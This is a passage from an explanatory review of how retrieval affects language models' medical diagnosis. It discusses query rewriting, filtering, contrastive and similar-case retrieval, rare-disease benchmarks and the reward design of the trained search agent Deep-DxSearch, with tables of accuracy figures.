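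A filter can't add passages that the search missed, so the other remedy changes the query. The model first answers the question step by step without any passages, and the retriever then searches with that answer alone. In a test on MedQA, the trained filter judged 32% of the passages found this way relevant, up from 13% with the original question. But the filter is given only the question and the passage, not the correct answer, so it may well accept a passage that strongly supports a wrong answer.

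The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on five exam-style tests when given 32 retrieved passages. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer choices, and MedXpertQA contains specialist questions on which experts score about 42%.

| Test | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Filter only | New query only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
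| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

The remedies helped most on MedQA, the test with the most patient histories. Plain retrieval lowered the score there by 3.6 points, but retrieval with the remedies raised it by 6.8, or by 9 with 16 passages. The total gain on MedMCQA was 12 points, the largest in the paper, but 9.2 of those points came from plain retrieval. On MMLU-Pro, the two remedies together did slightly worse than plain retrieval. The paper's supplement gives somewhat different figures for MedXpertQA, including 20.6% for both remedies, but the overall conclusion is the same.

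Kim and colleagues also tried two other retrievers, BM25 and a newer one that matches meaning, but neither was consistently better than MedCPT. Combining filtering and rewriting again helped on most of the tests. With BM25, the combination raised Llama's MedQA score from 64.8% to 74.4%.

GPT-4o gained less, with both remedies together raising its accuracy by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not improve on MedQA, MMLU or MMLU-Pro, where it already scored between 86% and 93%, and plain retrieval lowered its scores there. The two gains are a little less certain than their p-values of 0.013 and 0.027 suggest, because they are the best results from several settings for the number of passages.

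### When the first guess is wrong

When a query is built from the model's first answer, any error in that answer carries over into the search. Llama gets about a third of the MedQA questions wrong without retrieval, so about a third of these queries are based on the wrong choice. The retrieved passages may then support the mistake and make the model more confident in it.

The MedXpertQA results suggest that this doesn't always happen. Llama first answered 86% of those questions incorrectly, yet it scored higher with the new queries. A step-by-step answer usually discusses several possibilities, so it may mention the right disease even if it settles on another. A query containing only the final answer would then leave out the right disease. Kim and colleagues don't report how many correct first answers became wrong after the search, so the size of the risk is unknown.

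Byeolhee Kim, Young-Hak Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, propose a way to reduce it. A language model writes two short texts about the patient. One, $H^+$, describes the likely diagnosis, and the other, $H^-$, describes the disease most easily mistaken for it. The score of a passage *d* is

$$S(d) = \text{Sim}(d, H^+) - \lambda \, \text{Sim}(d, H^-)$$

where Sim measures how close two vectors are and λ, normally 1, sets the size of the penalty. Passages about the lookalike disease move down the ranking. If the two texts are very similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of the useful information as well, so a refined version of the method lowers λ as the similarity rises.

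The method helps when the model's first guess is right and the collection has many passages about a similar disease, but it could do harm when the guess is wrong. In Rose and colleagues' example, a nine-year-old girl has croup, but the model put whooping cough first and croup second. With whooping cough as $H^+$ and croup as $H^-$, the formula would rank passages about croup lower.

In published tests on MedQA, three small models scored 36–46% when the search used the question, 45–52% when it used an imagined answer passage (a method called HyDE), and 49–53% when it used the two contrasting texts. But searching with a guessed answer can do much worse than searching with the question. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, HyDE cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, from 74% to 48%, while the contrasting texts raised it to 81%.

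These gains are hard to interpret, however. A model with 72 billion parameters wrote the texts for answering models with 7 to 9 billion, so the search may only have passed on the larger model's knowledge. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. With ordinary retrieval, Llama-3-8B got 42% of the yes/no questions right, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-7B got 40% on MedQA, where Xu and colleagues measured 54% with ordinary retrieval. The main results don't include a run without search, so they can't show whether the models would have scored higher without it.

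### Retrieved text that displaces a correct diagnosis

Even a correct first guess isn't safe once the passages arrive. Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*, describe a system in which this seems to have happened often. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network reads simulated changes in ten blood-count values and picks the three most likely of 103 diseases.
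2. A program puts the changes into words, and a retriever finds the three closest entries in a reference collection. This collection has only 19 entries, based on British clinical guidance.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, receives the network's three picks and the three entries. It writes the most likely diagnosis, the alternatives, the evidence and any caveats.

The network ranked the correct diagnosis first in 88 of 96 cases (91.7%), but GPT-4o-mini's text included it in only 69 (71.9%). So in at least 19 cases, the correct diagnosis was at the top of the network's list in the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini did not mention it, even as an alternative.

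This outcome is likely because the collection's nineteen entries can't describe 103 diseases, so for most patients all three entries must be about something else. The prompt also allowed GPT-4o-mini to cite only those entries, so the model was given only the name of the correct diagnosis, but a matching description and a reference for the wrong ones. Feto and colleagues report that the model moved a diagnosis above the network's correct one when the retrieved text supported it. Their example is a case of polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that causes pain in the shoulders and hips.

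Feto and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini without the retrieved entries, so it might have dropped some of the correct diagnoses anyway. The patients were also artificial, with blood values generated from the records of only five people per disease. The network had learned these artificial patterns, but GPT-4o-mini had to compare a rough description of them with guidance about real patients. This gave the network an advantage it wouldn't have in a hospital.

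The retrieved entries supported the network's wrong answers about as well as its right ones, so checking them probably would not have helped a doctor spot the errors. GPT-4o rated this support on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.60 when the network was right and 3.63 when it was wrong, although it was wrong in only eight cases.

PubMed covers far more than 19 diseases, but only a few passages reach the model's prompt. In 37% of Kim and colleagues' exam cases, none of the 16 passages supported any part of the correct answer. In those cases, a correct diagnosis from the model's own knowledge would have had the same disadvantage as the network's picks, because the prompt would have contained no text supporting it and plenty of text about other things.

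## Which models and which diseases gain from retrieval

Retrieved text can correct a wrong diagnosis or displace a right one, so its net effect depends on how often the model is right without it. Let *A* be the model's accuracy without retrieval, *f* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that retrieval breaks. The change in accuracy is then

$$\Delta = (1 - A)f - Ab$$

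Suppose searching corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers but makes 10% of its right answers wrong. A model with 50% accuracy before searching would gain 15 percentage points, while one with 90% accuracy would lose 5 because most of its answers were already right.

Stronger models may also have a lower *f*, because they already contain more of the information a search returns. Two earlier results fit this hypothesis. GPT-4 did slightly worse with retrieval on all three exams in MIRAGE, and the average gain in top-5 accuracy on RareBench came entirely from the two 8B models. The same reasoning predicts larger gains for rare diseases than for common ones.

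### 25 models on the same radiology questions

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. In one question, a patient has a mass in the left atrium of the heart, and the model has to make a diagnosis from only four candidates, which are three kinds of tumor and a blood clot.

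The search relies on that short list. One model extracts the key concepts from the question, and a supervising program assigns each answer option to a separate module. The modules search Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and refine their queries if needed. GPT-4o-mini then writes a report with the evidence for and against each option, and the model under test reads it before answering.

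Wind and colleagues also tried a simpler system that searches once. The table shows average accuracy for 20 of the models, grouped by size as in the paper. The last two columns give *f* and *b* for the multi-step search, calculated from the published counts.

| Models | No retrieval | One search | Multi-step search | Errors fixed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 small (up to 8B) | 52.5% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 44% | 18% |
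| 7 mid-sized | 70.6% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 45% | 8% |
| 6 very large | 80.4% | 80.4% | 83.5% | 35% | 5% |

The multi-step search raised accuracy by 11 points for the small models and 3 for the very large ones. The very large models had far fewer errors to begin with, and the search fixed about a third of them. The small models changed their answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and some of those changes were probably due to chance. The smallest, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, gained 22 correct answers and lost 17, which looks more like guessing again than using the report.

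Four of the six very large models changed by two questions at most with the search, which fits Wind and colleagues' conclusion that such models don't need it because they learned enough in training. But DeepSeek-V3 improved by 10 questions and GPT-5 by 7, and GPT-5 lost none of its correct answers. Neither gain is significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but only two of the 25 models had gains that were. The search can also be slow. With it, Qwen 3-235B took 28 minutes per question instead of less than two, and got one more question right.

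A radiologist judged the report clinically relevant, with nothing wrong or off-topic in it, for 48 of the 104 questions. On those 48, the models' average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. On the other 56, it rose from about 66% to 69%. This is good evidence that the reports' content mattered, since a longer prompt alone should have helped both groups about equally.

However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports and may have added some of its own knowledge to the content from Radiopaedia, which weaker models could then use. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, a study of rare diseases, used a knowledge base made up entirely of ChatGPT-4o's answers, including the wrong ones. Any gain from it would show only that one model can copy from another.

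### Doctors with a search

The same radiologist also answered the 104 questions, first unaided and then with the reports, and went from 53 correct answers (51%) to 71 (68%), a gain of 17 points. The six models with about the same initial accuracy gained between 11 and 19 points. But some of the radiologist's improvement may come from memory, because they had already answered the questions once and had also graded the models' answers to them. On a separate set of 65 board-exam questions, the radiologist improved from 74% to 85%, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065).

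McDuff and colleagues tested ordinary search with 20 specialists in internal medicine on the study's 302 hospital cases. The doctors first listed up to ten diagnoses without help, then revised the list using either search or Google's medical language model. Their unaided lists included the correct disease in about 35% of cases. This rose to 44.4% with search and 51.7% with the model. The model alone reached 59.1%.

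Doctors' top-10 accuracy rose by about 9 points with search, on a task much closer to differential diagnosis than the radiology questions. Some of that gain may come from taking a second look at the case. The doctors used UpToDate in 34% of cases, Google in 30% and PubMed in 22%, so PubMed can account for only part of the gain. Doctors can also try other keywords and ignore a page about the wrong disease, which a single automatic search can't do.

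### Cardiology exams and rheumatology cases

*Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions for heart specialists. The questions range from diagnosis to treatment, so they test exam knowledge. The models searched 123 guidelines and textbook documents. All 14 improved, nine of them significantly. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column gives each model's gain as a share of its errors without retrieval.

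| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval | Gain (points) | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | 43% |
| Cohere Command | 32.3% | 50.6% | 18.3 | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | 46% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 | 9% |

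The weakest models gained most from retrieval, as hypothesized, but the largest gain, 33 points for Llama 3.1 8B, overstates how much the retrieved cardiology knowledge helped. Without retrieval, the model tended to answer "A" regardless of the question and scored 25%, as expected from guessing among four options, although it scored 67% on MedQA in Kim and colleagues' tests. Part of the gain came from the model no longer defaulting to "A" once retrieved text was added.

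Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained twice as much from retrieval as Mistral Large 2, despite starting from a higher score. Each model rewrote the question into its own search query, so a model that searches better could gain more from the same documents. Gains also varied between models of nearly equal size, so size is at best a rough guide to how much retrieval helps. On the 59 guideline questions used by Sivakumar and colleagues, retrieval raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 33% to 69% but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 50% to 54%.

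The rheumatology experiment does involve diagnosis, but of only ten patient cases. In *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2026) gave five models these cases and passages from treatment guidelines. They scored the diagnoses with F1, which combines the share of a model's diagnoses that are correct with the share of correct diagnoses that it finds. Mixtral 8x7b with retrieval had the best score, 72%, but Nemotron-70b scored 71% without it. Ten cases are too few for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

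The claim in the title also depends on what counts as small. Felde and colleagues include any model under 100 billion parameters, so Nemotron-70b counts as small too. Two rheumatologists judged 9% of all responses unfit for clinical use. Some recommended a treatment on the false assumption that the patient had already taken certain drugs.

### What an odds ratio of 1.35 would mean

Sivakumar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled studies of retrieval in clinical tasks and found an odds ratio of 1.35, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 1.53. The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. For a model that starts at 69%, as GPT-4o does on the DDXPlus patients, the calculation is

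$$\frac{0.69}{0.31} \times 1.35 \approx 3.00 \qquad\qquad \frac{3.00}{1 + 3.00} = 0.75$$

Accuracy would thus rise to 75%, with a range of 73% to 77% given the interval. Rose and colleagues measured 69% with PubMed and with Wikipedia. The pooled figure is an average across clinical tasks in general, so it predicts poorly how much retrieval improves a ranked list of diagnoses.

The same odds ratio that lifts a model from 40% to 47% would lift a better one from 90% only to 92%. Odds ratios allow for a strong model's smaller room for improvement, so comparing them is a fairer test of whether strong models benefit less. In the radiology experiment, the multi-step search had an odds ratio of 1.6 for the small models, 1.5 for the mid-sized ones and 1.2 for the very large ones. For the single search, the figures were 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The benefit still shrinks with model size on this scale, but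 less sharply than in percentage points.

### Models of late 2026

The models in these experiments date mostly from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones make far fewer diagnostic errors. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on cases that require asking questions and carrying out clinical actions as well as naming the disease. GPT-4o, the strongest model in Rose and colleagues' experiment, diagnosed 66.4% of the cases correctly, compared with 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.7% for Claude Opus 5.

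With an odds ratio of 1.35, retrieval would raise Claude Opus 5's accuracy by about 2 points, to 92.9%. Even if retrieval changed the result for only 5% of patients, an experiment would need about 800 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. One with 100 patients would almost certainly miss it.

Retrieval may help more with the steps before the diagnosis. On *KlinikeBench*, Claude Opus 5 met all of the requirements in only 29.4% of cases, and the 31 models on average completed the required actions in 27.9%. Clinical guidelines often list the tests for a suspected disease, so a search could plausibly help a model that knows the diagnosis but skips the tests, though *KlinikeBench* doesn't test whether it does.

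*PanCanBench* (2026) comes closest to testing how search affects diagnosis by recent models, but it contains questions about pancreatic cancer rather than patients to diagnose. Web search did not significantly change the scores of GPT-5 (p = 0.65) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (p = 0.25), although the models searched for more than 80% of the questions. With search, they sometimes left out correct information that they had included without it. For example, one model described the phases of clinical trials when it answered from memory but not when it could search.

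Neither of those models is among the strongest of late 2026. No study seems to have compared the ranked lists of diagnoses that current frontier models produce with and without search yet.

### Do models know less about rare diseases?

If retrieval helps where models lack knowledge, it is most likely to help with rare diseases, which they diagnose less accurately. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the coded findings of 2,000 real patients with genetic diseases. The models had to give five ranked diagnoses without a list to choose from. For diseases that affect at least 1 in 100,000 people, eight small models ranked the correct diagnosis first in roughly 40% of cases. For rarer diseases, none of them exceeded 4.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 18.6% on the rarer diseases, or 22.4% when it could reason before answering.

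When every disease counts equally, regardless of its number of patients, accuracy is two to six times lower for the rarer diseases, rather than roughly nine or more times lower.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, compared whole patient collections in a meta-analysis of 15 studies. They counted a disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in a million. The last column shows the range of the best results from models working alone:

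| Patient collection | Ultra-rare diseases | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 20–24% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 16–20% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 32–46% |
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% |

Accuracy is highest on the collection with the fewest ultra-rare diseases, but rarity can't be the only factor. MAC Medline and RareBench have nearly the same share of ultra-rare diseases, yet accuracy is about twice as high on RareBench. MAC Medline takes one patient per disease from individual case reports, whereas RareBench often has several patients with the same disease.

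Rarity is also only a rough proxy for how much has been published about a disease. A disease with a hundred known patients may have a large literature if its genetics are interesting. Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that differ in rarity but are mentioned equally often in text. The accuracy gap between rarer and less rare diseases stayed about the same, which is evidence against the idea that models do badly on rarer diseases simply because their training data contains too little about them. However, the study had too few matched pairs to settle the question.

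Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, gave six models the names of 10,892 rare diseases and asked for the typical findings. They then compared the answers with Orphanet, a catalog that experts maintain. Counting only exact matches, fewer than a tenth of the findings on either list were on both for a typical disease. But the models described very rare diseases about as well as less rare ones, with no meaningful correlation between overlap and prevalence. Such low overlap could make a real difference hard to see, but a more forgiving measure that gives credit for similar findings showed no correlation either.

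### Describing a disease and recognizing it

Groza and colleagues then loaded the models' descriptions into LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by how well a patient's findings match a stored profile of each disease. LIRICAL did as well with profiles written by Claude 3.7 as with Orphanet's, and almost as well with GPT-4's. It did better with another set of expert profiles. But when the same models diagnosed the same patients directly, they rarely ranked the correct disease in the top ten for more than 10% of patients.

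So the models could describe many diseases that they failed to recognize from the findings. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* reports a similar result for 9,290 patients with 798 rare diseases. Disease profiles written by language models led to better rankings than direct diagnosis by a language model, and ranked the correct diagnosis first up to 129% more often. They also led to better rankings than profiles written by experts.

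If a model can already describe a disease once it has the name, looking up the disease by name will add little. The search has to help the model get from the findings to the name, and searching for the model's own first guesses can't do that.

Conventional diagnostic software already does this. Programs of this type often weight each finding *t* by its information content,

$$IC(t) = -\ln\frac{n_t}{N}$$

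where $n_t$ is the number of diseases with that finding and *N* is the number of diseases in the database. Among 8,000 diseases, a finding listed for 2,000 of them scores 1.4, and one listed for only 10 scores 6.7. In the girl with tuberous sclerosis, the pale patches would probably count for more than the seizures, which occur in a great many genetic diseases.

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program that many diagnostic laboratories use. They tested all of them on 5,213 published cases, without genetic data:

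| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (best language model) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

The gap is widest in the top ten, where Exomiser included the correct disease for 22 more patients per hundred. None of the language models used retrieval, and they were early models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024. Several of the researchers helped to develop Exomiser. The comparison may also favor Exomiser because its disease profiles draw on published cases, possibly including some of those in the test.

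Jiang and colleagues controlled for this kind of overlap. On the rarer diseases, their matching program still ranked the correct disease first in 25.6% of cases, compared with 15.8–22.4% for DeepSeek's 2026 models. The software's lead over the best language models has therefore narrowed and may have disappeared, since the difference is too small to be sure of. Exomiser reached only 13.3% on these cases, but its score isn't directly comparable because it ranks genes rather than diseases.

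### Retrieval for rare diseases

*Rare disease diagnosis using knowledge guided retrieval augmentation for ChatGPT* (2024) reports the experiment that most directly adds text retrieval to a language model for rare diseases, but it is small, covering 30 diseases with findings taken from case reports in PubMed. For each case, its system, RareDxGPT, retrieved three documents from a collection covering 717 rare diseases and gave them to ChatGPT 3.5.

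| Prompt | ChatGPT 3.5 alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | 40% |
| With a request for an explanation | 23% | 43% |
| With a role to play | 23% | 40% |

With the plain prompt, retrieval added one correct diagnosis out of 30. It added 17 and 20 points with the other prompts, mostly because those prompts made ChatGPT worse without retrieval. When each system used its best prompt, the difference was two patients. Retrieval did make the results less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, which is useful, but the experiment is too small to show that retrieval improves diagnosis.

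Nguyen and colleagues' meta-analysis reports more favorable results. Systems with added help ranked the correct disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models alone. But the help included retrieval, extra training and multi-step agents, and the two groups were tested on different mixtures of patients. The choice of patients can affect accuracy more than the help does. DeepRare, a system that searches for evidence, scored 29% on one collection and 73% on another.

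Four of the papers compared a system with its own baseline on the same patients, and the added help raised accuracy by 4.5 to 36 points. Nguyen and colleagues rated every result in the meta-analysis at high risk of bias, most often because the test patients may have been in the models' training data. That would raise the baseline's accuracy too, so it could hide or exaggerate any benefit of retrieval.

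A newer model also improved with outside evidence. According to AADC News' *AI framework improves rare disease diagnosis support in pediatric cases*, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced clinically useful candidate diagnoses for 64.4% of 270 patients on its own, and for 75.2% as part of KGRD, a system that combines and checks several kinds of evidence. The 11-point gain is large for a model of this strength, but it comes from the whole system, not retrieval alone. For patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, whom many doctors had already failed to diagnose, the best version of KGRD produced useful candidates in only 34.8% of cases.

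One study in the meta-analysis gives the clearest sign that retrieval can fill a gap in a model's knowledge. It tested MINT, a model with extra training on rare-disease patients. MINT ranked the correct disease first for 47.6% of new patients whose disease had appeared in its training, but for only 7.0% of those whose disease had not. A system with retrieval reached 13.8% on the unfamiliar diseases, which is about twice MINT's rate but still low.

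## Retrieving similar patients and training models to search

Similar-case retrieval searches the records of earlier patients instead of medical articles. Unlike most articles, such a record starts with the findings, in roughly the same form as a new patient's, and ends with the diagnosis.

Rose and colleagues built it into the part of MEDDxAgent that writes the ranked list:

1. A small auxiliary model turns every solved case and the new patient's profile into vectors.
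2. A program picks the five cases whose vectors are nearest to the new patient's.
3. Those five cases go into the prompt with their diagnoses, beside the new patient's profile.
4. The language model writes its list.

All the vectors have length 1, so the distance between two cases *a* and *b* depends only on the angle θ between their vectors:

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

The distance is 0 for identical texts and grows as the texts diverge. It reflects how similar the descriptions are, so two patients of the same age with the same main complaint can be close together even if they have different diseases. Similar-case retrieval therefore needs a collection that contains other patients with the right disease, described in similar terms.

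### Three collections, two large gains

Rose and colleagues tried this with plain prompts and with reasoning prompts, which have the model reason step by step before answering. The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent with reasoning prompts. Each cell gives the score without example cases, then with the same five for every patient (fixed few-shot), then with the five most similar to the patient.

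| Model | DDXPlus | iCraft-MD | RareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 / 72 / 97 | 68 / 64 / 60 | 47 / 57 / 82 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 45 / 58 / 89 | 48 / 44 / 45 | 49 / 50 / 71 |
| UltraMedical-70B | 47 / 47 / 96 | 26 / 33 / 34 | 39 / 35 / 69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 45 / 51 / 97 | 27 / 34 / 30 | 24 / 36 / 65 |
| UltraMedical3.1-8B | 22 / 22 / 74 | 13 / 13 / 14 | 9 / 19 / 39 |

GPT-4o gained 26 points on DDXPlus and 35 on RareBench. With plain prompts and no examples, it scored 69% and 46%, almost the same as the baselines for those gains. Searching PubMed or Wikipedia for the same patients never produced gains close to these. Averaged over the five models, fixed examples added only 4 points on DDXPlus and 6 on RareBench, while similar cases added 45 and 32. Most of the gain therefore came from using cases that resembled the patient.

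We can learn little about medicine from the DDXPlus result, for the same reason we can learn little from the perfect scores that GPT-4 and Gemini got by searching DDXPlus records. The dataset has about 26,500 simulated patients per disease, so almost any test patient will closely resemble others with the same diagnosis. Llama3.1-8B diagnosed fewer than half of these patients correctly without examples, but with them it tied with GPT-4o at 97%. Since the weaker model caught up completely, both were probably copying the diagnosis from the examples. A program that picked the most frequent diagnosis among the five retrieved examples might do about as well, but Rose and colleagues didn't test one.

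RareBench is more interesting because its patients are real. The parts that Rose and colleagues used have six or seven patients per disease on average. Even when given similar cases, the models range from 39% to 82%, so the language model does more than copy from them. A hospital that keeps good records of the rare diseases it sees could plausibly get a similar benefit. But a disease with many recorded patients has more chances to appear among the five neighbors than a disease with one. In their error analysis of the full system, Rose and colleagues found that heavy reliance on the examples often pushed more frequent conditions above rarer ones.

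### Skin cases with no twin

GPT-4o's accuracy on iCraft-MD fell from 68% to 60%. The dataset has only 140 vignettes, and Rose and colleagues describe each as distinct, so the nearest cases will mostly be patients with similar-looking skin but a different disease. The five diagnoses in the prompt therefore often don't include the right one.

The evidence that similar cases didn't help is stronger here than the evidence of harm. A net loss of eight patients in a hundred is significant in the exact McNemar test only if no more than 12 results changed. GPT-4o scored 64% both when a different auxiliary model chose the similar cases and when the examples were fixed, which suggests that half the drop was not caused by similarity. UltraMedical-70B's accuracy rose by 8 points. Averaged over the five models, similar cases changed accuracy on iCraft-MD by 0.2 points.

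Rose and colleagues don't say which records served as examples, so the test patients could have been among them. The skin cases are some evidence against this, because GPT-4o would very likely have scored above 60% if the prompt had included the patient's own vignette and diagnosis.

### Deep-DxSearch

In all these tests, the program retrieves cases in a fixed way and the model takes what it gets. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, trained a model to choose its own searches. Their system, Deep-DxSearch, has access to three sources:

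| Source | Contents | What the model searches with |
|---|---|---|
| Disease profiles | Typical symptoms of 16,371 diseases | Names of diseases |
| Patient records | 155,442 solved cases | A list of findings |
| Literature | 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, 3.31 million Wikipedia entries and 18 textbooks | Free-text questions |

At each step the model reasons, uses one of the sources, or finishes by naming up to five diseases. It can match findings against the patient records up to three times and search the literature up to twice, choosing PubMed, Wikipedia or the textbooks for each search.

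The matching works differently from MEDDxAgent's. Each finding gets a vector of its own, and the similarity between the query *q* and a recorded patient *i* is

$$\text{Sim}(q, i) = \frac{1}{n_q} \sum_{j=1}^{n_q} \max_{k} \cos(q_j, p_{i,k})$$

where $q_j$ is one of the $n_q$ findings in the query and $p_{i,k}$ is one of the recorded patient's findings. For every finding in the query, the program looks for the closest finding in the record, and then it averages these best matches. "Drooping eyelid" can therefore match "ptosis", and a long history doesn't have to fit into a single vector. The formula ignores findings that the recorded patient has and the new one lacks, so records with many findings have an advantage.

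In one published example, a 58-year-old man had a drooping eyelid, numb hands and feet, worsening muscle weakness and protein in his urine. The model looked up several kinds of muscle and autoimmune disease, then searched the patient records, which returned people with Guillain-Barré syndrome and other diseases of nerve and muscle. It searched again with the urine protein and muscle inflammation added, and found a patient with lupus. The model then looked up lupus for the first time and searched PubMed for a link between lupus and drooping eyelids. Its final list put dermatomyositis first and lupus, the correct diagnosis, second.

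In this case, a patient record supplied the name of the disease, and PubMed came in once there was a name to search for.

### What the training rewarded

Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training case several times, a program scores every attempt, and the training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In the last stage of training the score was

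$$R = \sigma_f \, \sigma_{\text{div}} \, (0.3\,\sigma_m + 0.3\,\sigma_s + 0.4\,\sigma_d)$$

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. The terms are:

- $\sigma_f$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise, so a formatting error wipes out the whole score.
- $\sigma_{\text{div}}$ drops below 1 when the model keeps repeating the same sequence of actions.
- $\sigma_m$ rewards matching. The model gets 0.5 if a retrieved patient has the correct diagnosis, and loses 0.1 for each query, up to 0.3.
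- $\sigma_s$ rewards literature searches that bring up the correct disease. It is the cube root of the share of words that match, which is generous to partial success: an eighth of the words already earns 0.5.
- $\sigma_d$ rewards the diagnosis. It equals $0.2 + 0.6s + \sigma_m$, where *s* is the word overlap between the model's diagnosis and the recorded one.

Matching counts twice, since $\sigma_m$ also appears inside $\sigma_d$, and the effect is odd. Take two attempts that each make one matching query and earn full marks for the literature search. An attempt that finds no patient with the right disease but still gives the right diagnosis scores 0.55. An attempt that finds such a patient and then gives a completely wrong diagnosis scores 0.66. (Succeeding at both scores 0.90.)

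This may matter less than it seems, because a model that finds the right patients will usually make better diagnoses. Zheng and colleagues report that an intermediate training stage devoted to matching patients improved final diagnostic accuracy more than one devoted to diagnosis. The share of cases for which the 20 best-matching records included a patient with the correct disease rose from 25.8% before training to 60.4% afterwards, which is more direct evidence of better searching than any accuracy score.

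### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

The main version of Deep-DxSearch uses MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. The table shows top-1 accuracy on test cases from the same datasets as the training cases:

| | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o with the same sources | 24.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.0% | 34.0% |
| Deep-DxSearch | 42.2% | 52.5% |

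Giving GPT-4o the sources raised its accuracy on common diseases by 5.2 points. The trained system scored another 18 points higher, although it uses MedGemma, a far smaller model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn how to search the data as well as have access to it.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the model also learned other things from the training. Three quarters of the cases in these datasets were used for training, so the model could learn which diseases are frequent in each dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the diagnosis directly, raised MedGemma's accuracy on rare-disease patients from a Boston hospital from 16.4% to 42.3%, so a large gain on a familiar dataset doesn't require search.

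The scoring also favored the trained model. Apart from some permitted modifiers such as "acute" or "bilateral", an answer had to match the recorded name exactly, so "fatty liver" was wrong for a patient recorded as having "hepatic steatosis", and "haemophilia" didn't match "hemophilia". Deep-DxSearch could learn the preferred names from thousands of training cases, with a reward that depended on using them, while GPT-4o had to guess them.

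The unfamiliar datasets are a fairer test, and the lead there is much smaller. Zheng and colleagues put Deep-DxSearch 29.7 points ahead of standard retrieval on familiar datasets and 9.7 points ahead on new ones. (The larger number is also exactly the gap for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of online consultations, where it scored 19.6% with standard retrieval and 49.3% after training. It may not be an average at all.)

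Two datasets were new to Deep-DxSearch. On Mendeley, which is built from published associations between 85 common diseases and their symptoms, it scored 52.7%, 5.8 points more than MedRAG. On rare-disease patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, it scored 46.3%, compared with 35.8% for MedRAG and 45.1% for MAC, a system in which language models play several doctors discussing the patient. The lead over MAC is about ten patients out of 798. During this test, Deep-DxSearch could also search the records of about 5,000 other Xinhua patients, so its sources included many similar cases.

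Still, learning to search seems to generalize better than learning diagnoses. Ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on the Xinhua patients from 17.5% to 9.6%, presumably because the model had memorized patterns specific to other datasets. Deep-DxSearch still outperformed standard retrieval on both.

Three doctors also diagnosed 150 patients with and without help. Their average accuracy was 45.6% unaided, 60.9% with DeepSeek-R1 and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch. DeepSeek-R1, without search, thus provided about two-thirds of the improvement seen with Deep-DxSearch. The doctors found Deep-DxSearch's reasoning easier to follow, but they rated the system 2.0 out of 5 for saving time, compared with 4.0 for DeepSeek-R1, because they had to read the evidence it retrieved.

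### Taking the sources away

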